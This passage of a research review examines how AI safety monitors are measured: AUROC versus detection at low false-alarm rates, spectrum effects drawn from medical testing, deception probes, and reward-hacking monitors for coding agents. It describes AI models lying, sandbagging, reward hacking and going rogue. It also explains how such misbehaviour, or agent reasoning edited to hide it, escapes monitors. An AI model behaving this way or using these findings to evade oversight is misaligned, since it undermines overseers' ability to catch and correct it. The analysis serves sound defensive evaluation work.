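A detector with a much lower AUROC can still catch more attacks when false alarms are limited to 1%. On Llama-2, the baseline that measures only how surprising the wording is had a mean AUROC of 0.574, not far above chance, while MTK's was 0.935. Yet at the 1% budget the baseline caught 17.1% of attacks on average and MTK caught 12.5%. About half of the baseline's average comes from a single attack family that it caught completely, so it can't replace a broader detector, but it could be a useful addition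 to one.

These 1% figures are rough because, with 500 harmless test prompts, a 1% false-positive rate means only five false alarms. The measured rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%. The best classifier was at 0.4%, so it would probably catch somewhat more if it were allowed the full 1%. The averages also count each family equally, although one has only 19 prompts. None of this is likely to explain the gap between an AUROC above 0.9 and a detection rate below one half, but the study can't show how detectors perform inside much larger, newer models.

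Tehabsim and colleagues also tried to repair MTK by replacing 200 of its malicious reference prompts with ones resembling the first family, which it had been missing. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the first family from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who adds examples of a missed attack should therefore test all the other attacks again.

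### Deceptive and rogue agents

Deception monitors can also lose detection just as steeply when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, in which agents come under some pressure to mislead the user about what they did. The researchers replayed the transcripts through an open model and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its internal activity. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of deceptive sessions at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 56.8% at 2% and 100% at 5%.

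Those percentages come from only 37 deceptive sessions, of which the probe caught 7, 21 and then all 37 as the allowed false-positive rate rose. An AI judge assigned the labels. The false-positive rate counts individual neutral turns, and a session has many turns, so the share of honest sessions flagged could be higher than 1%. Still, a team's choice between a 1% and a 5% budget would determine whether the probe missed most of these deceptions or none, and the AUROC does not show this.

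A monitor that only answers yes or no has a single operating point, which may be a poor one. On *PreAct-Bench*, where monitors see only the innocent-looking early steps of a plan, GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms. Its precision at the assumed 8% base rate is therefore 100%, but it missed 31% of the unethical plans. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but its precision would be 35%. *PreAct-Bench* sets a standard, described as lenient, of at most 25% missed and at least 70% precision. None of the seven models in the main comparison met it. The closest, a version of Qwen3-30B, missed 27% with a precision of 89%.

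GPT-5.4's perfect precision is also less certain than it looks, because its true false-positive rate could be above zero even though it raised no false alarms in the test. If that rate were 1 in 200, precision would still be 92% at an 8% base rate but would fall to 12% at a base rate of 0.1%.

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation in *StepShield* for coding agents that go rogue, for example by stealing data or planting a hidden way back into a system. They measured error rates on 108 rogue sessions and 108 matched sessions in which the agent did the same task properly. A judge based on GPT-4.1-mini caught 95.4% of the rogue sessions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean ones, for an accuracy of 95%. If 8.1% of sessions were rogue, as in the benchmark's larger test set, 60% of the sessions it flagged would be rogue. A detector made of 847 pattern-matching rules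 caught 86% of rogue sessions but also flagged 78% of clean ones, so 8.9% of the sessions it flagged would be rogue, barely more than the 8.1% expected from picking sessions at random.

The judge's 60% precision is based on only six false alarms. With so few, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as low as about 2.6% or as high as about 11.6%, which would put precision at 76% or 42%. The clean sessions were also close counterparts of the rogue ones, so ordinary sessions might cause fewer false alarms. The test is good evidence that the judge beats the rules by a wide margin, but much weaker evidence of how many of its alarms would be real.

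### Is AUROC the wrong measure?

AUROC is useful for comparing probes because it depends only on how a probe ranks cases. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses it as the main measure for this reason. Different types of probe score cases on different scales, and a threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another. Accuracy at a fixed threshold would therefore make a probe with a badly placed threshold look like a bad probe, even though moving a threshold is easier than repairing a bad ranking.

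This is a good argument for AUROC over accuracy, including in early research, when nobody knows where a probe will be used. It is a weaker argument against the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which sets a separate threshold for each probe and so doesn't need a common scale either. A team that reads the 100 most suspicious transcripts each day also depends on ranking, but only at the top of the list. AUROC gives equal weight to the order of transcripts the team will never read.

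AUROC does not overstate a detector's performance when one class is rare, although many researchers believe it does. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated detectors on sets of 10,000 cases in which positives made up 1%, 10% or 50%. Each detector's AUROC stayed the same, because neither the true-positive rate nor the false-positive rate depends on the class sizes. For anyone who cares mainly about the highest scores, they recommend a partial AUROC, which averages only over low false-positive rates. In their simulation, a partial AUROC that stopped at a false-positive rate of 10% separated two detectors that the full AUROC could not, but rare misbehaviour would require a much lower limit.

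The usual suggestion for rare classes is a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the true-positive rate as the threshold moves. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) is a much-cited argument for it. Precision falls visibly when false alarms far outnumber real ones. The area under the curve (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision over thresholds set at each unsafe case's score.

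McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved how the two areas are related. Let π be the base rate, f the false-positive rate at a threshold, and s the share of all cases that the detector flags there. Taking averages over thresholds at the scores of the unsafe cases:

AUROC = 1 − average of f

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of f/s

AUROC weights the false-positive rate equally at every threshold. AUPRC divides each false-positive rate by the share of cases flagged at that threshold, which multiplies it by 100 when 1% of cases are flagged and by 2 when half are. Errors among the highest scores therefore affect AUPRC most.

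This emphasis helps when false alarms cause serious problems and the operator will act only on the highest scores. When misses are the main danger, the most important errors are unsafe cases with low scores, which AUPRC weights least. The choice of metric depends on what the operator will do with the scores, and knowing that the positive class is rare isn't enough to make it. McDermott and colleagues used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is generally better on imbalanced data. They found that authors often made the claim without a citation or credited it to papers that don't argue for it.

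AUPRC can also favour groups in which positives are common. In a simulation with base rates of 5% in one group and 1% in another, selecting changes by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group. In the more realistic version, the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Real datasets showed the same bias where the groups' base rates were far apart and mixed results where they were close. If a company's agents misbehave more often in coding than in email and it chooses monitors by AUPRC, it could end up with one that works well on coding but poorly on email.

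AUPRC changes with the base rate, so a value from a balanced test set is a poor guide to performance when attacks are rare. Richardson and colleagues showed that subtracting the base rate from AUPRC, or dividing by it, doesn't solve this. Abbasi and colleagues did better by recalculating precision at every threshold for a stated attack rate before averaging. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.879, this gave an AUPRC of 0.523 at a 10% attack rate and 0.232 at 2%.

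Even this corrected AUPRC can rank the wrong detector higher. In the same study, at a 2% attack rate, a detector that used only general behaviour scored 0.152 and AlignmentCheck with Llama scored 0.089. When both thresholds were set to catch 80% of attacked training sessions, the two detectors caught nearly the same share of attacks, but AlignmentCheck flagged 17% of safe sessions and the behaviour detector flagged 28%. Precision was 8.3% for AlignmentCheck and 5.4% for the behaviour detector. An operator who wanted to catch about 80% of attacks would therefore have done better with AlignmentCheck, despite its lower AUPRC. An operator who could review only a handful of sessions a day might do better with the behaviour detector, but would need its true-positive rate at that review limit to be sure.

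## Why do a detector's own error rates change when cases get harder?

A detector's true-positive and false-positive rates are averages over the cases that the validators collected. If the cases in real use are harder, both rates get worse, even if the detector hasn't changed. The Bayes' rule calculations so far leave this out because they treat the two rates as fixed, which is the usual textbook assumption. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a tutorial on medical statistics, treats them as stable "for all intents and purposes" and leaves the exceptions to more advanced articles.

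Some medical tests looked excellent at first but made more errors on harder cases. In *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett describe a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA). An early study found raised levels in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum, and much lower levels in healthy people and people with various other conditions. The test seemed promising for diagnosing the cancer or even screening for it. Later studies included patients with earlier stages of the cancer, and patients with other cancers or gut disorders that a doctor might confuse with it. The test was so much less accurate in these studies that doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening.

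*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the general idea to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. This problem typically arises in case-control studies, in which researchers recruit sick and healthy people separately. The sick people then tend to be what Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) call "the sickest of the sick" in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, and the controls tend to be the healthiest of the healthy. Researchers have good reasons to start this way, because such patients are easy to find and their diagnoses are certain. People who build safety benchmarks from blatant attacks and ordinary chat use the same design for the same reasons.

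### A worked example with blatant and subtle cases

Suppose a monitor's scores for each kind of case follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary safe cases average 0, subtle unsafe cases 1, hard negatives 1.5 and blatant unsafe cases 4. The operator allows 1% false alarms on ordinary safe cases, which puts the threshold at 2.33. The monitor then flags the share of each kind that scores above 2.33.

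| Kind of case | Average score | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe | 0 | 1% |
| Subtle unsafe | 1 | 9% |
| Hard negative | 1.5 | 20% |
| Blatant unsafe | 4 | 95% |

If b is the share of unsafe cases that are blatant, the overall true-positive rate is:

true-positive rate = b × 95% + (1 − b) × 9%

The monitor catches 87% of unsafe cases in a validation set where 90% of them are blatant. If only 10% are blatant in deployment, it catches 18%. The rate falls because the mix of cases changes, while the threshold, the base rate and the monitor's catch rate for each kind of case stay the same.

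AUROC also falls, from 0.97 on the validation mix to 0.78 on the deployment mix, so changing the threshold can't restore the monitor's original performance. To catch 87% of unsafe cases again, the operator would have to lower the threshold until the monitor flagged about 52% of ordinary safe cases.

Harder safe cases raise the false-positive rate, from 1% to about 5% overall if one safe case in five is a hard negative. With 10% of cases unsafe throughout, precision is 91% on the validation mix, about two-thirds when most unsafe cases are subtle, and 29% when the hard negatives are added too. The monitor also ranks subtle unsafe cases below hard negatives more often than above them, with an AUROC of 0.36. Nikolenko and colleagues measured a similar effect when they replaced ordinary safe prompts with harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

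An operator can't predict the 18% from the 87% alone, because many pairs of rates would produce the same average. Even an operator who has a separate rate for each kind of case must assume that the new subtle cases resemble the old ones. The operator must also know what share of cases are subtle, which is difficult when the monitor misses most of them.

The numbers are invented, and real cases don't fall into two neat groups. Medicine has decades of data on how large the effect is in practice.

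### How much easy cases inflate medical tests

Researchers who compare study designs usually measure accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both error rates in one number. With t for the true-positive rate and f for the false-positive rate:

diagnostic odds ratio = [t / (1 − t)] / [f / (1 − f)]

A test that catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy has an odds ratio of 36, compared with 1 for a useless test. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) compared odds ratios from studies with and without particular design flaws, using 184 studies of 218 tests. According to Pavlou and colleagues, case-control studies overestimated performance threefold compared with studies that recruited sick and healthy people together. If a threefold increase in the odds ratio were split evenly between the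 two error rates, the 80% test would appear to catch 87% of the sick and wrongly flag 6% of the healthy.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis on a new set of 31 meta-analyses covering 487 studies. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies of ordinary groups of patients. Other case-control studies had odds ratios only 1.1 times as high, which suggests that choosing extreme cases causes the overestimate and that recruiting the two groups separately matters much less. But the 4.9 comes from just five studies of two tests, and its confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3. The accuracy of one test, for a type of bacterial infection, was badly overestimated, while that of the other, a questionnaire about alcohol abuse, was much less affected. The effect is in the expected direction, but 4.9 is not a reliable estimate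 of its typical size.

The same analysis compared studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test with studies that selected patients by their symptoms. Odds ratios were half as high in the studies of referred patients (confidence interval for the ratio, 0.3 to 0.9). Rutjes and colleagues suspect that doctors skip the test for patients who are almost certainly ill or almost certainly well, so the patients who are tested are mainly the doubtful ones. A compute-heavy AI monitor that reviews only what a lighter filter couldn't settle would also get mainly doubtful cases, and its builders shouldn't expect it to match its score on unfiltered traffic.

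Individual tests can vary much more than these averages. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times as high in studies of women with symptoms as in studies of women without symptoms, and twice as high as in studies that included both. A percentage couldn't rise that far, so the measure must be an odds ratio or something similar. In the worked example, changing from mostly blatant to mostly subtle cases cuts the odds ratio about thirtyfold, which is a larger change than any in this medical evidence.

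Police drug tests offer a cleaner comparison, because researchers controlled how severe each case was. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) reviews the evidence that American prosecutors use to show that trained officers can recognise drugged drivers. In a 1985 laboratory study, researchers gave drugs to healthy young men and had officers examine them. For every drug given at different doses, the officers were worse at spotting the lower dose. The study's headline accuracies came from doses three and six times the usual prescription. Kane doesn't report the size of the effect, but its consistency across drugs is good evidence that severity caused it.

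A later field study of 173 arrested drivers removed the hard cases before the test began. Ordinary officers had already judged these drivers to be impaired by drugs, and a second, brief examination excluded anyone whose impairment wasn't apparent. The specialist officers then concluded that every remaining driver had taken drugs, so their 94% accuracy was simply the share of drivers who had. The study did show that some drugs were much harder to recognise than others, with a true-positive rate of at most 91% for PCP and 19% for cocaine.

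Newer technology has the same problem. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* (Han and Liu, 2026) reviews blood tests for oesophageal cancer, one of which caught 85.5% of cancers overall but only 77% at stage I and 56% at stage 0, the earliest stage and the one that screening most needs to find. Small tumours release less DNA into the blood, so the test has less to detect. Pavlou and colleagues also warn that case-control studies, which developers still commonly use for a first validation, may overstate the accuracy of AI systems that read medical scans.

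Some tests lose little accuracy when cases get harder. In *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of a blood marker for sepsis, the AUROC was 0.90 in six trials whose controls included healthy people and 0.85 in four trials whose controls were all ill with similar inflammation. The paper didn't test whether this difference could be due to chance. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found little change after removing four studies whose controls were not suspected of having the disease. The remaining five gave a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, though with so few studies the true-positive rate could be anywhere from 59% to 92%.

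A plausible reason for the tuberculosis result is that Xpert looks for the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium, which patients with other spinal diseases don't carry, however similar their symptoms. A detector is less likely to mistake lookalikes for true cases if it measures something that only true cases have. CEA is different because other diseases raise it too. A monitor that reacts to alarming vocabulary is more like CEA, since security researchers and novelists use the same words as attackers.

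### Why the base rate and difficulty often move together

A change in the base rate alone does not change either error rate. But whatever makes a disease more common in one clinic than in another usually also changes the mix of patients. A disease is less common among people screened from the general public than among patients at a specialist clinic, and the cases are milder.

The cervical smear test shows both changes at once. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) analysed data on 1,781 women in France who had a smear and then a more reliable examination. Some were attending routine screening, and others had come to a referral clinic because an earlier smear was abnormal.

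| Setting | Women | Share with disease | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 1,320 | 5% | 70% | 6% |
| Referral clinic | 461 | 62% | 93% | 40% |

The test caught more disease in the clinic than in routine screening, but it also raised far more false alarms. The healthy women in the clinic were harder negatives because each had already had a suspicious smear. The clinic's positives were easier, so "harder" has to refer to one class at a time.

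A doctor who applied the clinic's error rates to routine screening, correcting only for the base rate, would conclude that about 12% of positive smears were true positives. The actual figure was about 40%. The doctor's arithmetic would be right, but the test has different error rates in women screened routinely than in the clinic's patients.

Part of the gap came from the people reading the smears, who knew each woman's history in the figures above. When two pathologists read the slides without the histories and settled their disagreements by consensus, the true-positive rate was 75% in screening and 89% in the clinic, and the false-positive rates were 8% and 23%. Knowing that a woman came from the referral clinic probably lowered readers' threshold for calling a smear abnormal. An AI judge's threshold might shift in the same way if it is told in its prompt that misbehaviour is common, so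 an evaluator should keep that information the same when comparing easy and hard cases.

Usher-Smith and colleagues used a simulation to explain why error rates change when cases get harder, even if nobody's judgement shifts. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. Someone has diabetes, for example, if their true fasting glucose is 7.0 mmol/L or more, but laboratory measurements of glucose contain some error. That error rarely changes the result for someone whose true level is far from 7.0, but even a small error can reverse it for someone at 6.9 or 7.1. Error rates therefore depend on how many people are near the cut-off.

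In one version of the simulation, the whole population formed a single bell curve. Lowering its average made the disease rarer, and the true-positive and false-positive rates varied by up to 30 percentage points. In another version, sick and healthy people formed two separate humps with few people in between. With the same cut-off and 20% of people ill in both versions, the test caught 85% of the sick and wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy in the single-curve version, but caught 98% and wrongly flagged 1% in the two-hump version. The versions differed only in how many people were near the cut-off. Harm in AI outputs probably comes in degrees too, so a benchmark that leaves out borderline answers would make a detector look more accurate than it is.

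The pattern also appears in real studies, but it is weaker. Leeflang and colleagues found a significant link between prevalence and at least one of the two error rates in about a third of the 23 meta-analyses they examined. Usher-Smith and colleagues report that the false-positive rate in that work rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each extra percentage point of prevalence. The true-positive rate did not change consistently with prevalence.

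A much larger analysis did find that error rates change with prevalence. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) covered 6,909 studies and excluded case-control designs, in which researchers choose the prevalence. Within each meta-analysis, it compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds of catching a sick person were 1.47 times as high, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. A test that catches 80% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people where the disease is rare would therefore catch about 85% and wrongly flag about 19% where it is common.

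These are associations, and prevalence is probably a proxy for other factors. Murad and colleagues think the spectrum effect explains part of the pattern, but hospitals may also use different thresholds or check results against an imperfect standard. They couldn't separate these causes, partly because only 14 of the 92 reviews they drew on had discussed the spectrum effect. For someone choosing a monitor, a large gap between the test set's base rate and the expected one is still a useful warning that the two may contain different kinds of cases.

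### Effect or bias?

Many researchers call this variation "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", because the variation is real and doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake. They cite an exercise test for heart disease in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in patients with lower systolic blood pressure and by 3.8 in patients with higher pressure. Both figures can be right for their own patients. "Bias" wrongly implies that the test has one true accuracy, which a better study would find.

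Elie and Coste call a change in the error rates an "effect", and call it a "bias" only if it also changes the likelihood ratios, and therefore what a doctor can infer from a result. This distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because for any test better than chance, the two likelihood ratios together determine both error rates, so a change in either rate must change at least one ratio. For example, if the true-positive rate falls from 80% to 40% and the false-positive rate from 10% to 5%, an alarm still multiplies the odds by 8, but the absence of an alarm now multiplies them by 0.63 instead of 0.22. When Elie and Coste find an effect without a bias, they mean that their data showed no clear change in the ratios.

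"Effect" is a better name than "bias" for this change in error rates, but a claim that ignores the change can still fairly be called biased. For instance, a developer would be making a biased claim by advertising the 87% from the worked example to a customer whose unsafe cases are mostly subtle.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

People who attack AI systems adapt to detectors, whereas tumours don't become harder to see when a hospital buys a better scanner. A model may also adapt if its training penalises the misbehaviour that a monitor catches. In the worked example, the monitor catches 95% of blatant cases. If everyone behind those cases found a way to lower their scores by one point, it would catch 75%, and if they lowered them by three points, it would catch 9%. When attackers or models adapt, the mix of blatant and subtle cases depends partly on the detector, so a validation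 set that perfectly matched last month's traffic could soon be out of date.

Adaptation could also reverse the usual relationship between how common a problem is and how hard it is to detect. Where a disease is common, patients tend to be sicker and easier to diagnose, and Murad and colleagues found higher true-positive rates where prevalence was higher. But an AI agent's cheating might become common because it has become hard to notice, since the obvious kinds get caught and corrected. An operator therefore shouldn't count on a monitor's true-positive rate being higher where cheating is more common.

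An early cancer that a screening test misses will often grow, which gives the next test a better chance of finding it. Time may not help the operators of monitors in the same way, because a subtle flaw that an agent plants in software doesn't become more visible with age and can do its damage without ever crossing the monitor's threshold.

The comparison with medical tests is much better when nobody is trying to evade the detector. Most people who send a guardrail an innocent but alarming question don't know it exists, so they don't adapt to it, just as patients don't adapt to a blood test. The medical evidence is therefore a better guide to false alarms on these hard negatives than to missed attacks, which it probably understates.

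## How much worse do monitors do on subtle misbehaviour than on blatant misbehaviour?

In a study that the research organisation FAR.AI published in July 2026, a lie detector almost perfectly separated lies that Llama models told on instruction from truthful answers, but it flagged only 9% of one model's unprompted lies and 2% of a larger model's. Most other studies have found smaller gaps between blatant and subtle misbehaviour. Few of them changed subtlety alone, so how much worse monitors do on subtle misbehaviour is less certain than that they do worse.

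### Lies told on instruction and lies told unprompted

FAR.AI's *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* studies the detector as an aid to preference learning, a stage of training in which labellers compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. A plausible lie may fool an inexpensive labeller, so the method sends any answer the detector flags to a more reliable and expensive labeller. The detector is a probe that reads the model's middle-layer activations at the end of the answer. The researchers fitted it by logistic regression to answers already labelled truthful or deceptive.

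The scenarios give a model an awkward fact, such as a data breach, and a question from someone who should know about it. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B wrote truthful and deceptive answers. For most of the deceptive answers, the models were given an added instruction to deceive. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, then checked which answers were deceptive.

The probe's overall AUROCs, 0.94 on the smaller model and 0.98 on the larger, depend little on how well it detects unprompted lies. These made up only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 test lies and 122 of the larger model's 2,928. The AUROC for a mixed set of lies is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. A probe that ranked every instructed lie above every truthful answer, but did no better than chance on unprompted lies, would still score 0.98 on the larger model's test set.

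The researchers then compared each lie with a truthful answer to the same question and measured how often the lie scored higher. For instructed lies, this happened 90% to 100% of the time. For unprompted lies, it depended on the probe's training data:

| Model | Probe trained on the model's own answers | Probe trained on answers from other writers | Unprompted lies flagged at the threshold in use |
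|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 54% | 9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72% | 53% | 2% |

The 72% shows that one probe picked up some difference between unprompted lies and the truth, but the difference was too small to lift many of these lies above a threshold that worked for instructed ones. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would also produce many false alarms because the probe separates lies from the truth so weakly.

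FAR.AI doesn't consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed are so subtle. They mislead by omission, euphemism or selective emphasis, and several disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. In one scenario, a religious leader asks a logistics AI whether donation shipments have been safe. The AI knows that explosives passed through its checkpoint undetected. Both the "truthful" and the "deceptive" answer praise the system's record and then report the explosives in nearly the same words. The probe's scores for the two answers are within 0.01 of each other, and a human reader might well give them both the same label.

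Another check in the study supports this doubt about the labels. The researchers had GPT-4o label 200 answers from the original Llama-3.1-8B under two versions of its instructions. GPT-4o classed 30% of the answers as deceptive under the stricter version, which was also used to label the unprompted lies, and 23.5% under the older one. A person who reviewed the 27 disagreements without seeing either label agreed with the stricter version's label in only 15.

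The reply is persuasive for the four examples FAR.AI printed, but they are too few to show how many of the 393 unprompted lies have doubtful labels. Even if half of them were truthful answers that the probe was right not to flag, the probe would have caught only about 18% of the smaller model's real lies and 4% of the larger model's.

### Does a detector recognise the lie or the instruction?

A probe trained mostly on instructed lies might learn to recognise signs that a model is following an instruction to deceive, which would be absent when a model lies spontaneously. Luikham (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-70B in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* by training probes on each kind of lie and applying them to the other. The spontaneous lies came from scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so.

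Probes trained on spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of 98% on instructed ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest cases passed, so chance is 50%. Probes trained on instructed lies reached 89% at best on spontaneous ones, only 4 points below the 93% for probes trained on spontaneous lies.

The loss was much larger when the probes also had to identify the type of lie. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for probes trained on spontaneous lies.

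Luikham also found that the model's internal representations of the two kinds of lie partly overlap. The directions in the model's activations that separate each kind of lie from honest answers had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where 1 means the same direction and chance was about 0.01. This fits the probe results, since only part of what a detector learns from instructed lies carries over to the other kind.

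It is unclear why this gap is so much smaller than FAR.AI's. One possible reason is that Luikham's spontaneous examples had to pass a filter to count as honest or deceptive, which may have removed the most ambiguous ones. The 89% is also the best result from several combinations of training and test positions, so it may slightly overstate typical performance.

Neither comparison includes lies that a model has learned in training, which may matter most for safety. FAR.AI measured these separately, with the detector set to catch 99% of lies during training. After training, 34% of the smallest Llama model's answers were deceptive and went undetected, compared with 14% of the largest model's. Testing a detector on learned lies can be difficult, because a model trained to say something false might come to believe it, and so not be lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed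 seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Earlier results on these models, good or bad, are therefore hard to interpret.

The three researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, built 13 new test models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some, for example, act on a hidden belief that the user is a woman, or deliberately do badly at maths questions in English, and they deny it when asked. To check that the belief was real, the researchers set tasks that depended on it without mentioning it, such as translating a sentence into French, where the right word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6.

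The results, from June 2026, compare these trained lies with lies that a prompt induced in the underlying Qwen models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
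| Classifier of answers to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance because its threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, no longer suited these cases. FAR.AI's probe had the same problem.

Training doesn't explain all of the decline. When Cooney and colleagues used prompts instead of training to produce the hidden belief about gender, the first and third detectors still did little better than chance. They seem to have failed on this type of lie however it arose. The "did you lie?" probe reached 85% on the prompted version, so training probably caused that probe's decline.

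The starting detection rate may also be lower than published. The first probe follows a 2025 design that reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the rate to 73%.

### Cheating by coding agents

Agents that write and run code offer a different test of monitors, because they leave a record of actions as well as words. Their best-documented misbehaviour is reward hacking, getting a task marked as complete without doing what it asks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,632 successful hacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 across 331 tasks. In April 2026 the researchers reported how well GPT-5.4, acting as a monitor, could tell these hacks from 2,352 legitimate solutions. They showed it the full record,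 a version with explicit mentions of hacking removed from the agent's reasoning, and a version with only the actions and their results.

| What the monitor saw of each hack | AUROC | Hacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and full reasoning | 0.968 | 82% |
| Actions and edited reasoning | 0.947 | 62% |
| Actions and results only | 0.917 | 44% |

This is one of the few experiments that change only how openly the agent discusses its misbehaviour, since its actions are the same in every row. The AUROC fell by just 0.05, while the share of missed hacks rose from 18% to 56%.

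The comparison is flawed, though. The legitimate solutions have exactly the same average suspicion score in all three rows, so the researchers apparently scored them only once, with their reasoning intact. Removing that reasoning too might have raised or lowered their scores, so losing access to reasoning could hurt the monitors more or less than the table indicates.

The hacks may also have been easier to spot than natural ones, because a prompt had told the agents to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task. Many were crude, including 2,243 in which the solution passed the tests but contained no real logic. Editing the reasoning reduced detection most when a hack resembled honest work, such as using a trivially simple method that happens to pass. Detection also varied by agent, and from actions alone, the monitor's AUROC was 0.95 on GPT-5.4's hacks and 0.88 on Gemini's.

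Natural examples of misbehaviour are scarce. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. It includes 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking and 1,505 runs in which a prompt told the agent to misbehave, mostly by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). METR searched its existing records for natural sandbagging and found none, so it prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce it. Because the agent often mentioned in its reasoning that it had been told to sandbag, METR had another model edit those remarks out.

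The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 on reward hacking and 0.91 on sandbagging, and caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs at a 5% false-positive rate. The reward hacking runs included natural examples, while the sandbagging was prompted, but the two behaviours also differ in how visible they are. A hack usually appears in the agent's code, while much sandbagging leaves no trace in the output. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether natural misbehaviour is harder to detect than prompted misbehaviour of the same kind.

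The natural hacks may also be more blatant than average, because METR found them partly by investigating abnormal scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack". These methods would tend to miss a hack that produced a believable score and that the agent never discussed. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious, and that good results on MALT are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

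### How results vary between datasets and kinds of misbehaviour

A monitor's score on one collection of reward hacks is a poor guide to its score on another. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets into one benchmark and tested six inexpensive models as monitors on six of those datasets. Qwen 3.5 Flash did best overall, with an AUROC of 0.962 and an accuracy of 93%. Its accuracy was 96% on four of the datasets but 80% on the other two, MALT and TRACE (a benchmark of coding-agent sessions).

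Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout also scored lower on MALT and TRACE, by 11 to 13 percentage points. For these three and Qwen, the share of hacks caught fell by 25 to 28 points. The easier datasets include short tasks with an openly exploitable scoring rule, such as a recommendation letter scored partly on how many positive words it contains. MALT and TRACE contain long sessions of agents using tools. As Quan and colleagues acknowledge, the datasets also differ in length, format, type of hack and label quality, so the decline can't be attributed to subtlety alone.

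*AutoMonitor-Bench* controls for the task by pairing each of its 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same request. It sorts the misbehaviour into three kinds, intended to range from explicit to implicit. Safety violations include harmful answers and insecure code. In sycophancy and bias, a hint in the prompt leads the model towards a wrong answer. Specification gaming means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored.

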